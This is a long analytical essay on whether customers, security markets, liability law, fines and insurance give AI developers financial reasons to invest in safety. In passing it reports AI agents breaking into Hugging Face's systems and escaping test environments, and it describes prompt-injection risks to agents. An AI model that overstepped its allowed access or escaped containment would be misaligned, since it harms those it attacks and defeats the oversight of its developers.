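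Competition among developers seems to matter less in this model. Tsoy finds that a rival developer or a free open-weight model reduces the fees a developer can charge but not the amount of safety training it does, as long as switching is somewhat difficult and the developer can still make a profit. A deployer that switches to an open-weight model may have less safety training behind its product, because it loses the developer's continuing contribution.

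Anderson and Tsoy reach different conclusions partly because they assume different things about what buyers know. Tsoy assumes that deployers know how safe the developer has made its model before they negotiate, while Anderson assumes that buyers can't tell good security from bad. Both assumptions could hold for the same travel agency. It can count the complaints about bad legal advice and pay for a model that causes fewer of them, but it may have no idea how well that model resists hidden instructions.

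Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic harm, so his results give no reason to think that deployers would pay to prevent it. Deployers would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a pandemic that somebody started with an AI model's help.

### What people pay for in surveys and experiments

People say they will pay for privacy, which is easier to describe to them than safety. Zou, who works at Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and had them choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Their choices implied they would pay $11.20 a month to stop people from reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to stop the company from training models on what they wrote. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount for avoiding human review was $15.24.

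Far fewer, only 18%, had ever bought a plan for better privacy, although more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations. Some may have exaggerated their concern, and others may not have known what they could buy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations, and those who did know took more steps to protect themselves. This pattern favours Anderson's explanation, that people can't reward a quality they can't see, over the idea that they don't care.

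In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people decided, with real money at stake, whether to let an AI system personalise their shopping. Using it earned them more at first, but their data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the system, and so did about half of those who faced an equally costly random charge instead of a leak. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak put people off more than the random charge did. A developer with good security may therefore lose customers because it can't tell them how small the risk is.

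Participants then bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak in another round. On average, they bid more than the label was worth to them in money. But the sums were small, and the label was completely reliable, unlike any real certificate of AI security.

Imperfect information can also help. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could hand tasks to AI systems from a pool that contained good and bad ones. When they could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided most of the bad systems, which improved their results enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. They did not hand over more tasks, though. Even people with full information gave only about 58% of their tasks to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experiment tested accuracy, not safety, which is harder to put on a label. Poor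 sales also could not drive good systems out of the pool, whereas they would in the used-car market.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that greater trust in AI was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of being willing to pay anything for an AI agent. Among people who would pay, trust had no significant relationship with the amount. If this pattern holds for real purchases and customers notice safety, a reputation for safety might earn a developer more customers without letting it charge them more. However, the survey measured trust in AI generally, so it doesn't show that people would choose the safest developer.

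### What businesses ask for

Businesses have more money at stake and can put conditions in a contract. The conditions companies have described publicly mostly concern their data. Digital Realty, a data centre operator, gives staff an internal chatbot built on open-weight models and never lets customer data into outside developers' closed models, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026). Arora gave a similar reason for keeping his company's source code away from AI coding agents.

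The software company Retool rejected a leading model, Anthropic's Fable 5, because of a measure meant to improve safety. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it announced that it would keep users' data for 30 days for trust and safety purposes. Retool's contracts generally promise customers that all data is deleted. According to Hindustan Times, chief executive David Hsu said Retool never adopted Fable because it could not have guaranteed this. Anthropic has since given some customers control over the stored data. Hsu also said Retool now uses mostly OpenAI models, mainly because they are cheaper, and estimated that it spends about 20% less than it would with Anthropic.

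These companies care about security, but that doesn't lead them to pay a developer more for it. The simplest way to keep data away from a developer is to run an open-weight model on one's own machines, which brings OpenAI and Anthropic no revenue. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) notes that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries. If those industries choose them to keep control of their data, some of the customers most willing to pay for security are the hardest for OpenAI and Anthropic to win.

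A few executives' accounts can't establish what most businesses want. Buyers may examine a model's safety record privately and never mention it to a reporter. Better evidence would be contracts in which customers paid more for a model with lower measured rates of dangerous behaviour, or demanded refunds when it fell short.

### Safety as a brand

Anthropic is the closest thing to a market test of whether customers pay for safer AI, because it markets itself as safety-minded. On the cover of its prospectus, it describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It also told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

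Anthropic's sales show that a company can talk constantly about the dangers of its product and still sell a great deal of it. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. But customers may have chosen it for reasons other than safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed its lead at the time largely to its early focus on business customers, and corporate America also loved its coding tool. A company that buys Claude to write software also gets Anthropic's safety work, so its payment doesn't show how much it valued that work.

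Among consumers, greater trust does not always come with greater market share. Of the people in Zou's survey who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Claude's users were slightly more likely to pay for it, at 34% compared with 32% of ChatGPT's users.

Claude was also among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who had heard of it without using it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it. Zou's survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If use builds trust, Anthropic's reputation for safety would help it keep customers more than attract them.

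The summer of 2026 offered a rough test of whether businesses spend less on a developer's models after a safety failure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI publicly admitted it. By September, OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic in OpenRouter's spending figures. The finance company Ramp, which has 70,000 customers, also saw businesses spend more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in mid-September, for the first time since December. Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of that week.

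Customers may still have reacted to the intrusion. OpenAI had launched a cheaper set of models in June and soon afterwards cut the price of one by 80%, so it might have gained more without the bad publicity. Customers who wanted to avoid a developer whose agents had attacked someone had no obvious alternative, because Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30. OpenRouter's data mostly covers young technology companies, which may care less about safety than banks do. But any penalty for the intrusion was evidently smaller than the benefit of lower prices.

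### Leaving for cheaper models

Customers' shift to open-weight models is a stronger sign of what they value, since many are giving up a leading developer's safeguards to save money. Infostart reported that these models processed 56% of all text on the AI service run by Vercel, which provides tools for software developers, in August 2026, up from 7% the previous December. OpenRouter's American users made a similar shift, from 10% to 58% in a year, according to The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*.

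AT&T increased the share of its AI work done on open models from 20% in May to 40% by September. Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, said it was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. AT&T also trains open models on its own data, and they then do its particular tasks as well as closed models or better. In Tsoy's terms, AT&T has taken over some of the developer's work, though more for accuracy and cost than for safety.

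It is hard for safety benefits to outweigh savings this large. A company that spends $1 million a year on a closed model and can save 80% by switching should stay only if the closed model is worth at least $800,000 a year more to it, through better work or fewer accidents. It is easy to imagine a safer model preventing losses that large when it runs an agent that can move money between accounts, but hard to imagine when it transcribes customers' calls, one of AT&T's uses of AI.

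Measuring usage by amount of text exaggerates how much business the leading developers have lost. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent through Vercel, according to Yeni Şafak. If that figure covers the same period as the 56%, customers paid more than twice as much for each unit of text from Anthropic as from open models. They probably keep the expensive models for harder work, where quality matters most. Kulp also reported in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large businesses.

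So customers will pay much more for a better model, at least for some tasks. None of these figures shows how much of the premium is for safety, and the executives who explained their choices talked mainly about price, performance and control of their data.

### Paying to protect other people

Customers have much less reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits somebody else. Anderson passes on an observation by the economist Hal Varian that a person might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computer, but is unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it from being used in an attack on Amazon or Microsoft. Safety work on AI models divides in much the same way:

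| Safety work | Who mainly benefits | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing everyday errors | Deployers and their customers | Fewer complaints, after some use |
| Resisting hidden instructions | Deployers, and anyone a hijacked agent would harm | Very little, unless someone publishes a test |
| Limiting who keeps and reads conversations | Customers | A promise in a contract |
| Refusing to help make biological weapons | The public | Refusals, including mistaken ones |
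| Protecting model weights from spies | The developer and the public | Almost nothing |

A developer can reasonably hope to earn back money spent on reducing everyday errors, because its customers want fewer errors and eventually notice the improvement. Resistance to hidden instructions could also become a selling point if buyers come to trust independent tests. Better tests would not make filters against biological weapons a selling point, because a customer would gain almost nothing from buying a model with these filters, even knowing exactly how well they worked.

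Some work that protects the public makes the product worse for the people who pay for it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, some customers objected to its guardrails and to data being stored for 30 days. Stored conversations can help a developer catch someone planning an attack, but an employee may have to read a suspicious one to investigate it, and human review is what the people in Zou's survey would pay most to avoid. A developer that listens only to its customers will do less of this kind of safety work, even if those customers are perfectly informed.

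Customers may pay for AI safety that protects other people when harm to them would also hurt the customer. If hidden instructions make a travel agency's AI agent send fraudulent messages to thousands of people, the agency may lose business even though the victims were never its customers. The agency therefore has a reason to pay to protect them, up to the amount it expects to lose.

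## Security tools as a line of business

A business can check a tool that looks for flaws in its software, because an engineer can test whether a reported flaw is real. It can't easily check how well a developer guards its model weights. Buyers' trouble judging quality is therefore much less of an obstacle to selling security tools than to selling a secure product, and a developer can succeed at selling the tools while doing badly at selling a secure product.

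One test for separating the two kinds of income is whether sales would fall if the developer's own security got worse. A bank that pays Anthropic to scan its code gets the same list of flaws whether or not a spy has copied the model. The bank still has to trust Anthropic with the code, so a bad enough breach would probably reduce sales somewhat. But even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces to use its cyber-defence models by early September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

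### Models that find and repair flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the model it was holding back from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Palo Alto Networks among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software received access. They used the model to search their own programs and open-source ones for flaws that attackers could exploit.

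Anthropic had already found some old flaws itself. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

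Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Forrester's *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* calculated that this was five times the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current version at $8 and $40, 68% less than the original price.

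A scan of one program that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would have cost $375 with Mythos Preview and costs $120 with Mythos 5.2. At that rate, a company that scans 100 programs every week would have paid about $1.95 million a year and would now pay $624,000. These token counts are a guess, and customers also have to estimate their own. Forrester warns that a thorough scan by several AI agents could use millions of tokens, and that OpenAI's tools do not clearly show the cost beforehand.

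Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to everyone with safeguards that block risky cybersecurity work. Security teams that pass Anthropic's checks and buy Mythos are therefore partly paying to work without a safeguard that Fable has. A developer without safeguards would have no reason to sell two versions.

Anthropic also sells the model's results without giving customers direct access to it. Its Claude Security product scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it charged for these scans as ordinary usage, with no separate fee. This is convenient for customers but makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much Anthropic earns from security.

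OpenAI began selling in this market at about the same time. In March 2026 it released Codex Security, which tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes repairs, as Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) reported. The first month was free. Its wider programme, Daybreak, has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive work, such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Government defenders get half off Blue but not Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, went to a small number of approved customers in November.

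In September OpenAI pledged $1 billion over six months to help water utilities, community banks and other defenders with small budgets. The pledge consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out. Providing these will probably cost OpenAI less than $1 billion in computing power and staff time, if its prices include a profit. The pledge also works as a free trial, since a utility that has spent six months building its defences around Daybreak may well pay to keep it.

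Much less is known about sales than about prices. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, expects cybersecurity to become a "huge business" for the company within two years, and Anthropic told investors that cybersecurity was one of its most important near-term opportunities, according to Hindustan Times' *Hackers are running riot with AI. Its makers want to cash in*. Both companies had shares to sell or planned to sell them. Friar gave no revenue forecast when she discussed the subject with Bloomberg, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*.

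The opportunity is large in principle, since businesses spent $150 billion on security software in 2025. But the developers have to take much of that money from established companies, which also control who can log in to systems and help clean up after break-ins, tasks for which AI models are less useful. The models have also been better at finding flaws than at deciding which matter most and fixing them. When a test of both finding and fixing flaws was released in September 2026, Anthropic's best model passed fewer than half of the tasks, though a newer Google model has since scored 71%. Some people in the security industry also doubt that customers will trust companies that have had trouble controlling their own models.

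### Protecting AI systems

A separate group of companies sells protection for AI systems. Their products monitor what an AI agent does, filter what goes into and out of a model, or stop employees from giving a chatbot confidential files. Gartner (2026), which advises technology buyers and sellers, forecast that customers would spend $2.84 billion on such products in 2026, $4.78 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The forecast excludes ordinary security products that use AI (Tarre, 2026, *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*), so it probably excludes most of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell to defenders.

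This market is small but growing fast. In *Forecast*, another Gartner publication, Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025) expected total spending on information security to reach $244 billion in 2026, so protection for AI would be little more than 1% of it. Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, with nearly $170 million in yearly subscriptions, would already have about 6% of the market for AI protection.

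Large security companies have been entering this market by buying start-ups. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, CrowdStrike bought Pangea and F5 bought CalypsoAI. Gartner expects more such purchases because start-ups are crowding into the markets for protecting AI applications and controlling how employees use AI.

Only some of this spending results from developers' carelessness. Gartner expects companies to spend $433 million in 2026 on controlling how staff use AI, and they would want some control however secure the models were. It expects another $275 million to go to governance platforms, which help companies follow regulations and their own policies. The $508 million for protecting AI applications probably better reflects the gaps that developers leave, though some of it is needed because of customers' own mistakes,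 such as giving an agent access to too many files. Gartner labels nearly half of the total only as "other".

When a developer leaves a security gap, a security company usually earns the money for filling it, but the developer may still benefit. In the earlier example of two AI agents, the vulnerable agent saved a buyer $100,000 a year, but attacks cost the buyer $85,000, so the agent was worth $15,000. Suppose a security company offers a filter that stops three-quarters of the successful attacks for $40,000 a year. The buyer's losses fall to $21,250, and the agent becomes worth $38,750 after the buyer pays for the filter. The developer can then charge up to $23,750 more, although it did nothing about the problem.

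The filter also reduces a developer's reward for making its agent resistant. A fully informed buyer would pay $80,000 more for the resistant agent than for the vulnerable one without the filter, but only $56,250 more with it. Customers are better off with the filter, but when they can buy good protection, a developer loses less money by leaving its product unprotected.

Investors seem to have changed their minds about whether security companies would profit from AI. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and three other security companies fell by 5 to 11% after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, perhaps because investors feared AI would replace the companies' products. Yet by the autumn CrowdStrike's shares had risen 114% since the start of the year and Palo Alto Networks' 121%. Asianet Newsable attributed investors' interest partly to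 growing concern about AI-related risks. The investment firm Wedbush thought companies were shifting their security budgets to larger vendors more than they were increasing those budgets.

The developers and the security companies are also becoming each other's suppliers. In September 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to protect OpenAI's Codex agents and to build an OpenAI cyber model into its own product. As a Glasswing partner, Palo Alto Networks has used Mythos Preview, and it also sells protection for AI systems. The neglect that Arora, its chief executive, complained about therefore brings the company business.

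### Microsoft's paid logs

The breach of Microsoft's email service shows that a company can sell security and still be insecure itself. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* reported.

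The State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online before Microsoft did. Its staff had written an alarm called "Big Yellow Taxi" that searched detailed records of when somebody opened an email. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* explains that Microsoft supplied those records only with a premium product. The department had paid for that product, so it could warn Microsoft on June 16. Customers with the standard service were exposed to the same intruders but had no such records to search.

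Microsoft was charging customers extra for the detailed records needed to discover a failure in its own systems. There is an innocent reason for a fee, since storing these records costs money and many customers never look at them. But the State Department's alarm also helped other victims who had paid nothing towards it, so too few customers are likely to pay for such records if each decides alone.

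The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Schneier (2024) quotes this passage in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*. The review also described a corporate culture that gave too little priority to investing in security and managing risk. Microsoft's income from premium security products had evidently not prevented this.

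In July 2023, soon after the intrusion became public, Microsoft announced that standard customers would get detailed logs of email access at no extra charge. But Directions on Microsoft (2024), which advises Microsoft's customers, was still telling them to ask Microsoft to provide all log data without requiring them to buy premium products.

AI developers are in a similar position with code. OpenAI sells Codex, which writes code, and Codex Security, which checks code for flaws. BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* (2026) reports that Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cybersecurity research, said the company's defensive tools should help close the gap between how much code AI produces and how much security teams can protect. If Codex wrote safer code, customers would need less checking. OpenAI still has a reason to improve Codex, because customers can switch to a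 competitor's coding tool, but selling the checks weakens that reason somewhat.

### Gaining from the threat

The more serious conflict of interest concerns attacks on everybody else. Anthropic told investors in its October filing that a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as critical for cyber capability, on the same day it announced its $1 billion for defenders. Greg Brockman, its president, told a conference in November that companies would be only as well protected as the frontier model they used. If he is right, every defender has a reason to buy a better model whenever attackers can obtain one.

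As an invented example, suppose a developer could spend $30 million making a new model harder to misuse. Without that work, hackers would use the model, and businesses would spend another $1 billion on defence in response. A developer that sells no security tools has to weigh the $30 million against its own share of the harm. A developer that gets 5% of all defence spending would also lose $50 million in sales by doing the work, so the precaution would in effect cost it $80 million. This differs from Tsoy's model, in which accidents make customers poorer and the developer shares their loss, because here part of the customers' loss becomes the developer's income.

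The size of the conflict depends on whether attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. If they can, one developer's restraint would reduce neither the threat nor its own sales, and the extra $50 million would be irrelevant to its decision. The conflict is greatest for a developer that is well ahead of its rivals and of open-weight models, and has a large share of the defence market.

It would be unfair to conclude that developers created the danger in order to sell protection against it. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, without security-specific training. Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted access to their most capable cyber models, which reduces their sales now. Restricting access may help the companies later, since customers pay more for an ability that few others have, but it gives defenders time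 to fix flaws either way.

A subtler risk is that companies that profit from fear of AI-enabled attacks also supply much of the information about them. When OpenAI announced its subsidised products, it warned that such attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. The warning may well be right. Max Justicz, a start-up executive who studies security as a hobby, told Fernholz in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that one of OpenAI's models took two hours to find a flaw that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Other evidence is weaker. Hindustan Times opened its article on AI and hacking with the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but EconoTimes found nothing in the disclosures connecting the theft to AI.

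Justicz's case also shows how selling defensive tools could help attackers. He said he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photograph of his driving licence, and spent about $5,000 finding several flaws. He reported the Ubuntu flaw, and the software's maintainers repaired it. Someone with worse intentions could have joined the same way. Stricter checks would keep out more of these people but would also turn away paying customers, so the developer has a financial reason to be lenient.

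Developers can reply that income from security tools pays for defensive work that nobody else would fund. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and later promised $35 million in credits. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, one of the company's projects had reported 858 possible flaws in 41 open-source programs and produced 263 repairs, 143 of which maintainers had accepted. Those repairs also protect people who pay OpenAI nothing. Human experts check that project's findings before maintainers receive them, but Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects sends unchecked reports, so volunteers have to find the mistakes.

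The reply is right about the benefits but less convincing about where the money comes from. Both developers began giving away access before they had shown that security was profitable, so investors and other customers probably paid for much of it. Security sales might make such work easier to continue. They may also improve a developer's own defences, since in September OpenAI published the design of its internal system for finding and repairing flaws, and by November it was offering a product based on the same idea.

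Selling security tools also gives a developer a reputational reason to avoid breaches. Security teams know more about security than most buyers and may refuse to share their code with a company that cannot protect its own. But Microsoft had the same reason in 2023, with far more customers relying on it for security, and was still breached.

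## How liability, insurance and binding rules change the calculation

Customers give a developer little reason to prevent harm to other people, and selling security tools can weaken that reason further. Courts, insurers and governments can strengthen it by making carelessness more expensive or by reducing what a developer loses when it takes precautions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution would cost a developer $30 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer $500 million and other people $4 billion. On average, the precaution would reduce accident losses by $10 million a year for the developer and $80 million for everyone else, so a developer that considers only its own finances would turn it down. The table shows what could change that decision.

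| What changes | Cost to the developer | Saving to the developer | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 million | $10 million | No |
| Courts make it pay for half the harm to others | $30 million | $50 million | Yes |
| An insurer covers all the harm to others and prices the risk accurately | $30 million | $90 million | Yes |
| A government pays $25 million of the cost | $5 million | $10 million | Yes |
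| Courts make it pay for all the harm, but the precaution also loses it $100 million of business to faster rivals | $130 million | $90 million | No |
| The same, but a common rule slows every rival equally | $30 million | $90 million | Yes |

Imperfect liability can still work. In this example, the developer takes the precaution once it expects to pay for a quarter of the outside harm. But in a race, even perfect liability can fail. In the table, the developer skips a precaution worth $90 million because taking it could lose $100 million of business to rivals. Standards and audits work less directly, by letting customers, insurers and courts see who took the precaution.

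### Lawsuits over chatbots

No court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by October 25, 2026, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a survey of court records. The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not a product.

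In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. If other courts follow her, a developer that leaves out a standard safeguard could be sued much as a carmaker could for leaving out a seat belt.

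They have no final judgment to follow, however. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that Garcia and four other families agreed to settle in January 2026, on terms that were not immediately available. Garcia dropped her case for good in October. A secret settlement costs the defendant money, but other developers can't use it to estimate how much a similar accident would cost them, so they still have no reliable figure for a calculation like Gordon and Loeb's.

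The lawsuits may still have changed the product. In the autumn of 2025, before any court had ordered it to pay anything, Character.AI gave up part of its business by barring under-18s from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits were not the only pressure on the company, since California also passed chatbot safety laws that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

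OpenAI faces more cases. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who then killed his mother and himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) shows that the ruling addressed whether the suit could run alongside another over the same deaths, not whether OpenAI was at fault.

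On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without a basis that its products were safe. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. No court had ruled on any of the state suits by late October.

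Suits like these can help with the problem of hidden quality, because buyers have more reason to believe safety claims if developers have to pay for false ones. But the complaints also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give safety research more computing power. A developer that had never made such a pledge would have been harder to sue on that point, so a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should promise less.

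### Europe's new product liability rules

From December 9, 2026, anyone in the European Union who suffers an injury from defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date, but leading developers replace their models within months, so most of what they sell in Europe will probably be covered before the end of 2027.

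Several provisions apply well to AI. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable if that behaviour causes harm, and it cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning. Poor cybersecurity can also make a product defective. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that a hacker's exploitation of the weakness does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a person harmed by an agent that obeyed hidden instructions might have a claim against its developer.

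Victims also get help proving their case, which is otherwise very difficult when nobody can fully explain what a neural network did. A court can order a company to hand over evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

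The rules could move some costs from deployers back to developers. Tsoy's main model assumes that deployers bear the full cost of accidents, but under the directive the maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product. If a company builds an AI model into a health app and a defect in the model injures a user, the user can claim compensation from the model's developer. The two companies may still agree between themselves who bears the cost.

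The gaps are large, however. Only individuals, not companies, can claim. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for loss of data that they did not use for work at all. Purely financial losses do not count, so the bad advice that Tsoy's travel agency chatbot gave about cancelling a booking would not be covered. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not be covered either, because the victim was a company and OpenAI was still testing the models. If an unreleased model were stolen, its developer could also argue that it had never put the model on the market.

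A manufacturer also has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That could help AI developers, because methods for testing models are immature. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a single developer gains nothing by not looking for defects, though an industry that does little research into testing might. The defence also weakens over time for a developer that keeps control of its model through updates, because later discoveries count against it.

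EU governments have been slow to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on December 4 that Ireland had not published a draft. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI. National laws still govern claims that European rules do not cover, as *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains. Britain's Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but does not expect to finish its report until late 2027.

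### Fines and state laws

A regulator can fine a developer for failing to take precautions even if nobody has been injured. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% of its latest yearly revenue would be about $1.05 billion.

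This is a lot of money, but less than the $2.8 billion in revenue that a six-week delay might cost Anthropic, by the rough estimate given earlier. A developer also has to multiply the fine by the chance of receiving it. If Anthropic saw a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine, avoiding it would be worth about $210 million. That could pay for a good deal of monitoring, but it probably wouldn't persuade a company to postpone a major model. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, which may worry developers more than the fine.

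On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies in December, or possibly January, because their agents had broken out of test environments. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research. A Commission official said in October that the rules would not be applied during testing but would apply once a model got out and affected the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, a developer with a badly built sandbox faces no penalty until a model escapes from it. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader reading, in which the incidents could count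 as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would give developers more reason to fix a sandbox before an accident.

American states have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

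The fines are tiny for these companies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in less than eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These laws therefore have to work mainly through disclosure. A published framework gives customers, insurers and courts something to compare with a developer's conduct, and because every large developer has to publish one, staying silent is no longer the safest legal strategy. But each developer writes its own framework and can comply by promising little.

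### What insurers will cover

Insurance turns an uncertain future loss into an annual premium. If taking a precaution lowers the premium, a developer's managers can see the benefit in next year's budget without waiting for an accident. Insurers also have a reason to inspect the companies they cover, since they lose money if they mistake a careless company for a careful one.

Insurers have so far been wary of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded claims arising from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A business with such an exclusion has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, so it has a strong reason to choose a safe model, but it has no insurer to help it identify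 one.

AI models are hard to insure partly because one flaw can cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, about ten will claim in a typical year, for a total of $100 million, and the insurer can plan for that. If they all use the same model and one flaw would hit every business, the average yearly loss is still $100 million, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. Few insurers could survive that loss, so they charge much more or refuse coverage.

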